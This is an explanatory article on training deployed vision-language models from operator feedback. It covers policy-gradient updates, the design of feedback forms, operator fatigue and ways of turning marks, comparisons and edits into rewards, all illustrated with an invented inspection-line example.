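# Human feedback as a reward signal for continual learning in deployed vision-language models

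## The model, the operator and the training loop

Continual learning from human feedback trains an AI model after its release. People who work with the model judge its answers, software converts each judgement into a number, and further training makes well-judged answers more likely and badly judged ones less likely. Developers already run this loop on coding systems that handle only text. It would also be useful for vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, because the scenes their cameras capture keep changing after release. For example, a factory may start making a part that isn't in the training data.

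### Models that answer in words or in movements

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), often by cutting the image into patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels each, and computing a vector for each patch. A language model processes the text and writes the answer. A fusion mechanism lets the language model use the image vectors as it writes.

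The language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens, and training from feedback raises or lowers that product.

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model extended to output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name for systems that generate control commands directly from camera images and instructions, and excludes models that only choose among predefined skills. Google's RT-2 set the usual pattern, in which developers take a vision-language model already trained on internet data and train it further on robot data and vision-language tasks together.

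An operator is someone who uses or supervises the deployed model at work and can judge or correct its output. On an inspection line, a camera photographs each part, the model reports whether it shows a defect, and the operator checks the parts the model flags. Commercial inspection software is starting to support updates to such models. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a new MVTec Software feature for adapting deep-learning models to changing production. With a visual assistant, a technician might photograph a control panel and ask what a warning light means, then rate the answer, correct it or ask again. With a supervised robot, the operator watches it attempt a task and intervenes by taking over when the attempt goes wrong. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared model this way on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots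 and reached an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks.

These operators know different things. Someone supervising a robot can usually tell whether the tea got made. The technician sees every answer but may have asked because they didn't know what the light meant. The inspector can judge a part well but never sees most parts.

### An invented inspection line

The numbers below are invented. They describe one day on a line where the model receives 10,000 part images, of which 200 show defects.

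| | Defective parts | Sound parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the part | 160 | 340 | 500 |
| Model passes the part | 40 | 9,460 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model catches 80% of the defects, and 32% of its flags are correct. Its overall accuracy of 96.2% is a poor measure of its usefulness, because a model that passed every part would score 98%.

An operator marks each flag right or wrong. If the operator makes no mistakes, the day ends with 160 flags marked right and 340 marked wrong. Nobody examines the 9,500 parts that the model passed. In this hypothetical example, 40 of those parts are defective, which brings the day's total to 200 defective parts, but the plant has no way of knowing either figure.

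### Policy, reward and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or action, which receives a score called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers or actions more probable. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer or action a probability. The inspection line example uses a simple reward of +1 for a flag that the operator marks right and −1 for a flag marked wrong.

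The basic update, called a policy gradient, changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input (image and text), $y$ is the answer the model gave, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is a small positive step size. The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the answer's log-probability fastest. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the general form, a positive score makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the step grows with the size of the score.

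Suppose the model gives "defect" a probability of 0.70 on some image, and one weight, the log-odds of "defect", controls that probability. The gradient is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. With a step size of 1, far larger than real training would use, a mark of "right" adds 0.30 to the log-odds and raises the probability to about 0.76. A mark of "wrong" subtracts 0.30 and lowers it to about 0.63. A real network uses the same weights for every image, so the update also changes the model's answers on other images. As a result, 500 marks can improve answers on parts nobody judged, but training on a new part can also damage performance on an old one.

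The logarithm comes from the goal. Training tries to raise the average reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of that sum is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is just the average of $r \nabla \log \pi$ over answers that the policy itself produces. So the training program doesn't have to score every possible answer. It can let the model answer, collect scores and average. The catch is that the answers have to come from the same version of the model that is now in training. Answers of that kind are on-policy data, and feedback from a deployed model stops being on-policy as soon as the weights change.

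An answer without a reward contributes nothing to the update. On the inspection line, let $q$ be the probability that a given part is defective. Flagging the part gives an average reward of $2q - 1$, which is positive only if $q$ is above one half, while passing it gives zero whether or not it is defective. The +1/−1 reward therefore pushes the model to flag a part only when a defect is more likely than not, and it does not penalize misses. Training would remove many of the 340 false alarms and probably some of the 160 correct flags. If a missed defect is worse for the plant than an unnecessary check, the plant needs a different reward.

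Most practical methods replace the raw reward with the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than expected in that situation. A correct flag on a deep scratch that the model always catches has an advantage near zero, while a correct flag on a type of hairline crack that it usually gets wrong has a large one. Lambert notes that subtracting an expected value makes individual updates less erratic, and that it leaves their average direction unchanged provided the value doesn't depend on which answer the model gave.

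### Annotators before release, operators after it

Developers normally do this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, before release. Paid annotators compare answers and choose the better one. The developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the reward of answers nobody has judged. The policy then answers prompts from a fixed collection, and the reward model scores the answers. The developers use these scores to update the policy with policy gradients, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

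Human-annotated datasets for aligning vision-language models have been fairly small. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists sets of 1,400 examples (RLHF-V), 10,000 (LLaVA-RLHF) and 120,000 (MM-RLHF). *MM-RLHF* (2025) reports that training the open model LLaVA-ov-7B on the largest set improved its conversational ability by 19.5% and its safety by 60%. The invented line, at 500 marks a day, would pass 1,400 in three days and 120,000 in eight months. Each mark carries less information than an example in these sets because it judges a single answer to one narrow question, but the marks are a by-product of work the plant already pays for.

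A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, and an assistant that appears to remember its user is retrieving notes stored separately. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that this wastes the experience a deployed model gets from a huge range of real tasks.

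Part of the argument for using that experience is that it is more realistic than simulation. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues trained Composer, a text-only coding model in the Cursor editor, on real users' responses because they found users much harder to simulate than the computer that runs the model's commands (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*). In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and came from a product with enormous traffic. An inspection line has a narrower task and far less data, so the Composer result doesn't settle how well the same approach would work there.

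There are also good reasons for freezing the weights. Unlike paid annotators, operators have other work to do and give feedback when it suits them, and some users are hostile. Transformer observes that a model which updated on every piece of user feedback would be easy to corrupt, and that even well-meaning users could eventually make it forget its original training. The obvious protection is to collect feedback in batches and test the updated model before anyone uses it.

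### One turn of the cycle

"Continual learning" has two meanings, and a deployed model needs to do both kinds. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, use the term for a system that keeps getting better at one job. *Lifelong Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it for learning a stream of different tasks over time, where the difficulty is to avoid losing the earlier ones (catastrophic forgetting). Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, gives an industrial case from Bosch, where 25 product configurations arrived over five years and the older ones stayed in production. The task there was predicting maintenance needs from sensor data, without images or human feedback. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define continual reinforcement learning as the setting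 in which the best agents never stop learning, which plausibly describes a factory that keeps changing its products.

On the inspection line, one cycle would run like this:

1. The plant deploys a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model.
2. For each part, the system logs the image, the question, the model's answer and the probability the model gave that answer at the time, say "defect" at 0.70. This last item is the logged probability. Nobody can reliably reconstruct it later unless the exact checkpoint and settings survive.
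3. The operator marks the flag right or wrong.
4. Software converts the mark into a reward and attaches it to the logged answer.
5. The training program updates the weights. Where the log contains answers from an older checkpoint, it uses the logged probabilities to correct for the difference.
6. Engineers test the new checkpoint, on old part types as well as new ones.
7. If it passes, it replaces the old checkpoint and the cycle begins again. If it fails, the old one stays.

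In the third step, the judgement can be the user's next message rather than a button press. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on these messages in text-only chats, without any ratings.

Suhr and Artzi ran the full cycle eleven times with people playing a computer game. A human leader typed instructions to an automated follower, which moved around a 3D world with a first-person view and collected cards. The leader could press a positive or negative button at any moment. Over 46,573 instructions, the share the follower carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, at a total cost of $15,944. The follower was a small purpose-built network, so the study is evidence about the loop and only indirectly about today's vision-language models. Artzi and other colleagues later applied the idea to one of these models, in a method called RESPECT.

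Some of that rise came from players learning what to ask for and how to phrase it. To measure this, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last versions side by side, without telling players which they had. The first version now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so the model accounted for about 13 points of the improvement, which was most of it. A plant that compared only January's figures with June's would wrongly attribute to its model any gains that came from its operators' learning.

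Their study doesn't test forgetting, because they retrained from scratch on all the accumulated data each round. Feuerriegel notes that high-volume manufacturers often can't do that, since the machines generate too much data to keep.

How often to run the cycle depends on traffic. Jackson and colleagues produce a new Composer checkpoint in about five hours, from billions of tokens of use, partly to keep the data on-policy or nearly so. They also report that the signal is noisy enough to need large batches. The inspection line gets 500 marks a day, too few to fill large batches that quickly, so it must either wait longer between updates or reuse marks given to an older checkpoint's outputs.

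### Sparse, noisy and biased feedback

Feedback is sparse when few answers get a judgement. On the invented line, 500 of 10,000 answers get one, or 5%. In Suhr and Artzi's game, where players had a strong incentive to give feedback, 63.1% of actions received it. Sparse feedback slows learning, and collecting more feedback helps. Robotics papers also call a reward sparse when it comes only at the end of a task. In Wang and colleagues' fleet, for example, a robot earned 1 for finishing successfully and 0 otherwise.

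Noisy feedback contains random mistakes. Suhr and Artzi checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong. If the inspector mismarks one flag in twenty at random, 25 of the day's 500 marks are wrong: 8 real defects marked as false alarms and 17 false alarms marked as defects. A correct flag then earns 0.9 on average instead of 1. The signal is weaker but still favors correct flags, and with enough marks the errors largely average out.

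Feedback is biased when its errors or gaps lean to one side, and collecting more of it doesn't help. An inspector who agrees with the model whenever a part is hard to judge trains it to treat its doubtful flags as correct, and every shift strengthens the effect. The line's feedback is biased even when the inspector is perfect, because the inspector marks only the parts that the model flagged. After ten days with a perfect inspector, the log holds 5,000 marks, but none of them covers the 400 defective parts that the model passed in that time.

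## Designing the feedback form

Training can use only what the form on the operator's screen collects. If operators can only mark an answer "right" or "wrong", their feedback won't show which word was wrong. If they have to type an explanation for all 500 flags a day, they will type less and less, or stop. The designer has to decide what operators judge, how and when they judge it, and whether they may decline.

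Suppose the inspection model also writes a short description with each flag, such as "Scratch beside the left bolt hole, label missing", and outlines the suspect area.

### What the operator judges

Reviewers can judge an answer fastest by giving it a single mark, which converts easily into a reward. But many answers are partly right. If a model reports a scratch and a missing label, and only the scratch is real, a mark of "wrong" lowers the probability of the whole sentence, including the correct part about the scratch.

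Labeling segments of a sentence can give a less noisy signal than labeling the whole sentence, especially when a long sentence contains one small hallucination (a statement about something that isn't in the image). *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) describes a reward model that checks each segment for hallucinations. The experiment used known segment boundaries, so its results are an upper bound. On a factory line, the operator would have to mark those boundaries.

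The outline is worth rating separately from the flag, because a model may correctly flag a cracked part but outline a harmless reflection. A single rating for the whole answer would still reward that flag.

With a robot, the operator can judge one movement or the whole attempt. A plant could also skip the form and record what the operator does with each part the model flags. This takes the operator no extra time, but an operator may release a part because there is no scratch or because the scratch is within tolerance, and the log wouldn't show which.

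### Ways of answering

A yes/no mark takes one press, but how much information it carries depends on how many answers were possible. If the model can answer only "defect" or "no defect", marking one wrong identifies the other as right. When a technician asks the model what a warning light means, marking the answer wrong rules out only that explanation.

Marking the wrong words narrows down the error. Replacing them supplies the right answer, which developers can also use as an example for the model to imitate. Free text lets users report things the form's designer didn't anticipate, such as "somebody moved the lamp this morning", but someone has to read it or software has to convert it. For actions, *CueLearner* (2025) proposes a middle way, in which the trainer picks a hint about how to improve the action but doesn't need to know the best one. For a robot arm, the hint might be "further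 left".

Comparisons, the usual form of annotator feedback before release, can in theory narrow down the reward more than demonstrations or corrections can. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of an agent's path through a task, and each piece of feedback rules out some sets of weights. A demonstration or correction ranks only paths that begin in the same state, whereas a comparison can rank any two paths, so the full set of comparisons leaves fewer candidate rewards. The proof does not account for mistakes in the feedback or for the operator's time.

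*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two feedback tools used for equal time, one for comparing pairs and one for comparing whole groups. Expert users gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each tool. Policies trained on the group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on pairs, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

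Asking reviewers to compare answers adds little on the inspection line. Choosing between "defect" and "no defect" for one photograph is the same as marking the flag right or wrong, and comparing longer answers would require the model to write a second one that nobody needs. Other tasks will favor other formats. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots trained on human feedback and found no format that suited all of them (*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

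### When to ask

The form can appear on a schedule or only when the operator opens it. Coroiu and colleagues tested both in a virtual-reality factory. Participants sorted objects while a robot carried crates past two other robots, and they answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or down. The question appeared at every third crate taken to the conveyor belt for 21 participants, while the other 23 opened it whenever they wanted.

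Participants gave more marks when prompted on a schedule than when unprompted (9.2 per person compared with 5.2), with no credible difference in mental workload or time per prompt. But 93% of the prompted marks were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones. The unprompted marks agreed much better with how safe participants said they had felt in a questionnaire after the session.

A likely reason is timing, since a prompt that arrives after the alarming moment reaches the participant when they are calmer. The study's design may have exaggerated the difference, because the scheduled prompts coincided with completed deliveries. The robot also always stopped before a collision, so participants could reasonably call any distance "sufficient". Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people who gave no feedback. A plant can't exclude operators who never open the form, and their silence doesn't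 show whether they approve.

The inspection line can use both methods. The operator can fill in the form for every flag, and a separate button can stay on the screen for reporting problems the operator notices at other times.

### Whether to allow "cannot tell"

A "don't know" button can help when the person looking at a case has no clear answer. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 30 crowd workers sorted phrases that people had written about either a laptop or a jacket. For the phrase "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", 63% chose "don't know / unsure". Without that option they would have had to guess, and a guess looks the same as a considered judgement in a training log. But operators can also press the button to avoid judging hard parts, which are often the ones the model most needs to learn.

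Unclear answers are still usable. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image benchmarks, counts all unclear answers as correct and then all as wrong to get an upper and a lower bound. If the inspector marks 150 of the day's flags right, 325 wrong and 25 "cannot tell", the share of correct flags is between 30% (150 of 500) and 35% (175 of 500). The true figure in the example is 32%.

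### Four input methods compared

In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) measured how much effort different inputs take and what feedback they produce. Participants watched short video clips and checked a one-sentence description of each. Each participant used only one feedback method: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing free text. They had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips. Half of the descriptions were correct, 25% had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were completely wrong.

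The researchers excluded 13 of the 149 participants because their average quality scores were below 60%. Of the remaining 136, 31 selected words and 35 used each of the other methods. Their median age was 20, and they took part for extra credit.

To score quality, the researchers split each sentence into components, such as the person, the action, the object and the place, and computed the share that the participant handled correctly. People who replaced words or wrote free text could score above 1 by adding correct details. A yes/no answer scored 1 or 0. The researchers left descriptions without errors out of the main analysis, but including them gave the same trends.

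The researchers adjusted response times for the length of the clip and the sentence, so the results rank the methods by speed but don't show how many minutes each takes. Yes/no feedback was fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing free text both took over three standard deviations longer than selecting words, and overall didn't differ significantly from each other. Participants sped up with practice, mostly after the first 25 clips.

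Over the whole session, free text had the highest average quality score, and the other three methods didn't differ significantly. Some of that lead comes from the scale, because a yes/no answer can't score above 1. In the last quarter, clips 76 to 100, the free-text score fell below the scores for selecting and replacing words. By then participants were writing free text faster than others were replacing words, which suggests the free-text writers had become less careful. If slower participants ran out of time before the last quarter, their absence may also explain some of the fall.

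All this happened within half an hour. The participants had no stake in the model, so operators who depend on one might keep up the effort for longer. Still, designers who rely on typed feedback should expect it to get worse over time.

### From feedback to model accuracy

Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA, on 80 clips, with 10 more for validation and 10 for testing. Each model received a clip, its description and a participant's feedback, and had to classify the description as accurate or inaccurate. In some versions, a language model, Llama 3, first rewrote the description as a sentence meant to reflect the feedback.

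| Feedback in the prompt | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, original | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten | Video-LLaVA, original | Video-LLaVA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Both models scored 100% when the researchers trained them only on correctly matched clips and descriptions.

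The rewriting was meant to give the benefits of free text with only the effort of a click. It worked for replaced words, because the participant had already supplied the correction, but it failed for yes/no marks. For example, one description was "Person carries bags of books up the stairs", but the person was carrying paper towels. A "no" doesn't show whether the mistake is the person, the bags or the stairs, so Llama 3 had to invent a correction. With such sentences, Video-LLaVA's score fell from 65% to 26%, which was lower than with no feedback. A plant that collects yes/no marks should store them without rewriting them.

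The experiment can't support ranking the kinds of feedback by their value for training, as the table seems to do, mainly because the feedback was in the prompt. In the yes/no condition, the prompt included a user's "no" judgment of the description, followed by nearly the same question for the model. A model could match the participants' accuracy by copying their answers, without using the clip. An inspection model has to judge a new part before any operator has commented on it.

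The scores also seem to depend on more than how useful the feedback is. Video-LLaVA did worse when the prompt included the words participants had selected as wrong (57%) than when it said only that the description was inaccurate (65%), even though both prompts said it was inaccurate. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that participants disagreed about which words were wrong, but the wording of the prompt could also be responsible.

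Ten test clips are very few. The unrounded accuracy for replaced words, 83.6%, can't come from ten single answers, so the researchers probably tested each clip with feedback from several participants. This adds no new scenes, so one difficult clip could still shift a score by about ten points.

The researchers also used no rewards. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and never used a mark to make one of the model's own answers more or less likely. The results show that both models could use what participants wrote and that invented detail does harm, but not whether a hundred free-text comments are more useful as rewards than a thousand yes/no marks.

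### How people misread feedback forms

Even a well-chosen input fails if people overlook or misunderstand the form. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with the online marketplace eBay in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They inspected 40 consumer products with generative AI features and found that eight had no feedback mechanism for those features. Then 24 eBay employees evaluated a selection of the forms, and 13 eBay users tried a prototype.

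Some forms hid their buttons in menus or showed them only when the user hovered over the output. Option labels included jargon such as "overactive refusal". Most forms didn't explain what would happen to the feedback, and many didn't let users undo a mistake. Nearly all collected negative feedback, but far fewer collected positive feedback in the same detail. Forms for judging images were much rarer than forms for judging text, which is a gap for anyone working with vision-language models.

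The prototype had thumbs up and down, followed by an optional form. For complaints, the form listed eight preset problems above a text box. After sending it, the user saw a thank-you message with an "Unsend" link for six seconds. All 13 participants noticed thumbs placed below the output, but some missed thumbs laid over an image. Participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the item just generated or to the whole feature. They generally preferred thumbs to a five-star scale, which one participant said had "too many shades of gray". Most didn't realize they could choose several presets, and many overlooked the "Unsend" link until the interviewer pointed it out.

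Frik and colleagues recommend labels that name exactly what the user is judging, six to eight preset options with "Other" at the end, and optional detail throughout. Their participants worked from imagined problems, and the study measured what they understood but did not test whether their feedback would improve a model. eBay funded the work and employs two of the four authors, but the other two ran the user tests.

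Operators who use a form every day will soon learn where its buttons are, so the part of the study about finding them matters less in a plant. Ambiguity about what a button refers to is a bigger problem, because an operator can misread it the same way 500 times a day.

Roboflow's *Detections feedback in Vision Events* introduced a form of this kind in May 2026 for companies that run machine vision systems on Roboflow's software. Roboflow's *Operator Feedback* explains that a reviewer can type a comment before clicking "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Inconclusive", which saves the mark at once. The software stores the reviewer's name and the time. A user with permission can delete a mistaken mark, and an audit log records the deletion. In a separate step, one person goes through the reviewed images and decides which to use for training. This second review can catch mistakes before they affect the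 model, but it takes more staff time. A plant that converts marks into rewards automatically would have to remove the reward whenever someone deletes the mark.

### Operator time and fatigue

The late drop in free-text quality suggests keeping marking sessions short, though studies of professional image inspectors are more reassuring. European rules limit airport security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, followed by a 10-minute break or a different task. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no drop in performance over 60 minutes of simulated screening, with or without breaks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month follow-up study in the field. Its results suggest that 30 to 40 minutes are feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration fades, according to the newsletter of the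 Swiss security-research center CASRA (2023).

The largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), analyzed mammograms from more than a million women, read by 360 experts who set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. The experts detected cancers at the same rate over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, because they raised fewer false alarms.

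That is good for patients, but it may not be good for a training signal. One explanation Taylor-Phillips and colleagues consider is that readers become more reluctant to call something suspicious as a session goes on. An inspector who changed in the same way would mark a faint scratch as a defect at eight o'clock and as a false alarm at ten, and the model would receive opposite rewards for the same kind of part. The log should therefore record how long the inspector has been marking parts.

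Breaks also matter for the operators themselves. *Take a break* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 45 breast screeners, self-reported fatigue averaged 44% in those who had no break during a session and 33% in those who had one.

Giving feedback can also change what people think of the model. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively correct answer, even if the system was improving. Inspection is a task of this kind, so an operator who marks more than 300 false alarms a day may well come to underrate the model.

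### A form for the inspection line

The operator on the invented line already examines every flagged part, so the feedback form should be part of the screen used for that examination. It shows the photograph with the outline and asks, "Does this part have a defect?" The buttons are "Defect", "No defect" and "Cannot tell". They describe the part without mentioning the model, which makes their meaning clearer and may slightly reduce the operator's tendency to agree with the model. A scratch within tolerance counts as "No defect".

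If the outline misses a real defect, the operator drags it to the right place, so the plant can reward the flag and the outline separately. After one in five false alarms, the form offers an optional list of reasons (dirt, reflection, permitted mark, blurred photograph, other). An undo button stays on the screen until the next part appears, and the log records any later deletion. Choosing "Cannot tell" sends the part to a second inspector.

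The estimate below uses the split of 150, 325 and 25 marks given above. It allows 4 seconds per mark because *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* reports that X-ray screening takes an average of 3 to 5 seconds per image. It allows the second inspector 36 seconds, the median time per woman in the mammogram study. The other times and numbers are guesses.

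| Task | Cases per day | Seconds each | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine and mark a flagged part | 500 | 4 | 33.3 |
| Choose a reason for a false alarm | 65 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Move a misplaced outline | 15 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Type a comment | 10 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Second inspector examines a "cannot tell" | 25 | 36 | 15.0 |
| Total | | | 57.4 |

The operator spends about 42 minutes and the second inspector 15. The optional details take only about 9 of the operator's minutes. Requiring a typed comment on all 325 false alarms would add 108 minutes, and the later comments would probably be the worst.

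These figures depend heavily on how hard the parts are to judge. At 36 seconds each, the 500 flags would take five hours.

The flags arrive about once a minute over an eight-hour shift, so the operator would rarely have to mark many photographs in a row. If the plant prefers to mark them in batches, three sessions of about 14 minutes would stay within the European limit for X-ray screening. The operator can also use the same three buttons for parts that the model passed. Marking a hundred of these parts a day would take another 6.7 minutes and give the plant its first information about missed defects.

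## Turning a judgement into a reward

The inspection form collects inspectors' marks and the outlines they moved, but the policy-gradient update needs a number for each answer. The plant has to choose how to convert this feedback into that number, and a careless choice can train the model to flag every part or none.

### Right, wrong and silent

So far a right flag has earned +1, a wrong flag −1, and a passed part nothing. More generally, let a right flag earn $a$, a wrong flag $b$ and an unjudged pass $s$. With $q$ again the chance of a defect, flagging the part earns $qa + (1-q)b$ on average and passing it earns $s$. Training therefore pushes the model to flag the part when

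$$q > \frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

| Right flag | Wrong flag | Unjudged pass | Flag when the chance of a defect exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% (flag everything) |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 100% (flag nothing) |

A wrong-flag value of −0.25 suits a plant where a missed defect costs four times as much as a false alarm. With a value of −1, the day's 160 right and 340 wrong flags total −180. With −0.25 they total +75, so the same marks now favor flagging overall. If wrong flags score zero, the model can flag every part without penalty. If unjudged passes score +1, silence counts as approval, and no flag can score higher than an unjudged pass.

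The values also depend on each other. If operators checked every pass and the plant gave −1 for each missed defect as well as +1 for each one caught, it would count the same defect twice and lower the threshold from 20% to 11%. "Cannot tell" earns nothing until the second inspector decides.

Adding the same constant to every answer's reward, like subtracting an expected value, shouldn't change the average on-policy update, but it can help in practice. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model on simulated feedback and saw its performance rise and then collapse. Adding a small positive constant to every reward signal prevented the collapse.

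### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reviewer who prefers answer A to answer B hasn't given either of them a number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, supplies one by assuming that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. A reward model learns the scores by adjusting its weights until the formula gives the reviewers' choices the highest possible probability. *VL-GenRM* (2025) describes this as the general approach for vision-language reward models too, with the image as an extra input.

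Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If a reviewer picks A, the update widens the gap with a strength of 0.27 (1 − 0.73). If the reviewer picks B, the update narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. When reviewers pick A 73% of the time, the updates cancel out on average and the gap stays at 1.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to the score of every answer about one photograph changes nothing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning across prompts or checkpoints. A factory can't sensibly accept every description that scores above 0.8, but it can compare two descriptions of the same part. Asghari and colleagues turn this comparison into a reward by subtracting one half from the predicted probability that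 an answer beats the other. If the scores differ by 1, the better answer gets +0.23 and the worse one gets −0.23.

Right/wrong marks can train a reward model without any pairs. The model is a classifier that predicts the chance that an answer will be marked right. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy this loses. They took a public set of text-only comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labeled it good or bad. A classifier trained on these single answers was 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. The inspection line would need 200 days to collect 100,000 marks.

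### Ratings that drift

Some people judge the model while it is acting, by pressing buttons or moving a slider. TAMER, an early method, accepted −1, 0 or 1 and used the number as the reward. The later GUIDE accepts any value from −1 to 1. Another method, COACH, treats the rating as an advantage, which makes sense if people rate behavior against what they have come to expect.

Raters' expectations change over time. Someone watching an agent search for treasure may reward it for exploring at first, then penalize the same wandering later. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) looked for this drift in ratings from 50 people, each of whom guided agents for 5 minutes in a bowling game and 10 minutes in each of two search games. It found that the same person had rated nearly identical moments very differently at different times, though this was less clear in bowling. A reward model trained to predict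 the raw ratings has to fit these contradictions.

Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, uses each rating only in comparison with others from the same few seconds:

1. Take a window of 10 consecutive ratings, which covers about 5 seconds, and compare every pair. This gives 45 comparisons.
2. Call a pair a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. Train a separate Bradley-Terry reward model on each person's comparisons.

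If three ratings in a window are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.20, the first two tie and both beat the third. A person who later becomes stricter and rates everything half a point lower will produce the same comparisons. Ten ratings produce 45 comparisons, but these hold less information than 45 separate judgements would.

Ji and Chen pool people's views by having all 50 reward models vote on every pair. Each vote counts as 1 for A, 0 for B or 0.5 for a tie, and the average becomes the label. If 35 models vote for A, 10 for B and 5 for a tie, the label is 0.75. A final reward model learns from these labels, so it also learns how strongly people agreed.

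The agents then trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the search games, with no human watching. For the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the individual reward models beat GUIDE in all three games. For all 50 people, the individual models did slightly worse than GUIDE in one search game. The voting version did best with either group, and in the two search games it beat rewards that experts designed by hand. A single reward model trained on everybody's data worked well in bowling but less well than voting in the search games.

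These were small agents in simple games, and every moment in a window belonged to the same task. But consecutive photographs on an inspection line show different parts, so comparing a deep scratch with a faint one five seconds later would mostly teach the reward model which parts are easy. Windows suit a supervised robot better than an inspection line. Voting needs enough people to average out their individual habits, and it won't remove a habit they all share.

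### Three uses for a correction

Suppose the model writes "Scratch beside the left bolt hole, label missing" and the operator changes "missing" to "present". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano et al., 2026) describes three ways to learn from such an edit. The model can imitate the corrected sentence, or it can learn to prefer the corrected sentence to its original. The amount of editing can also serve as a penalty, which is 0 if the operator changes nothing. Here the operator changed one word in eight, so the penalty is 0.125 and the reward is −0.125.

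Word-level edit distance is the easiest measure to compute, but it ignores meaning. Changing "left" to "right" counts the same as changing "the" to "a", and polishing a clumsy but accurate sentence counts as a larger edit than either.

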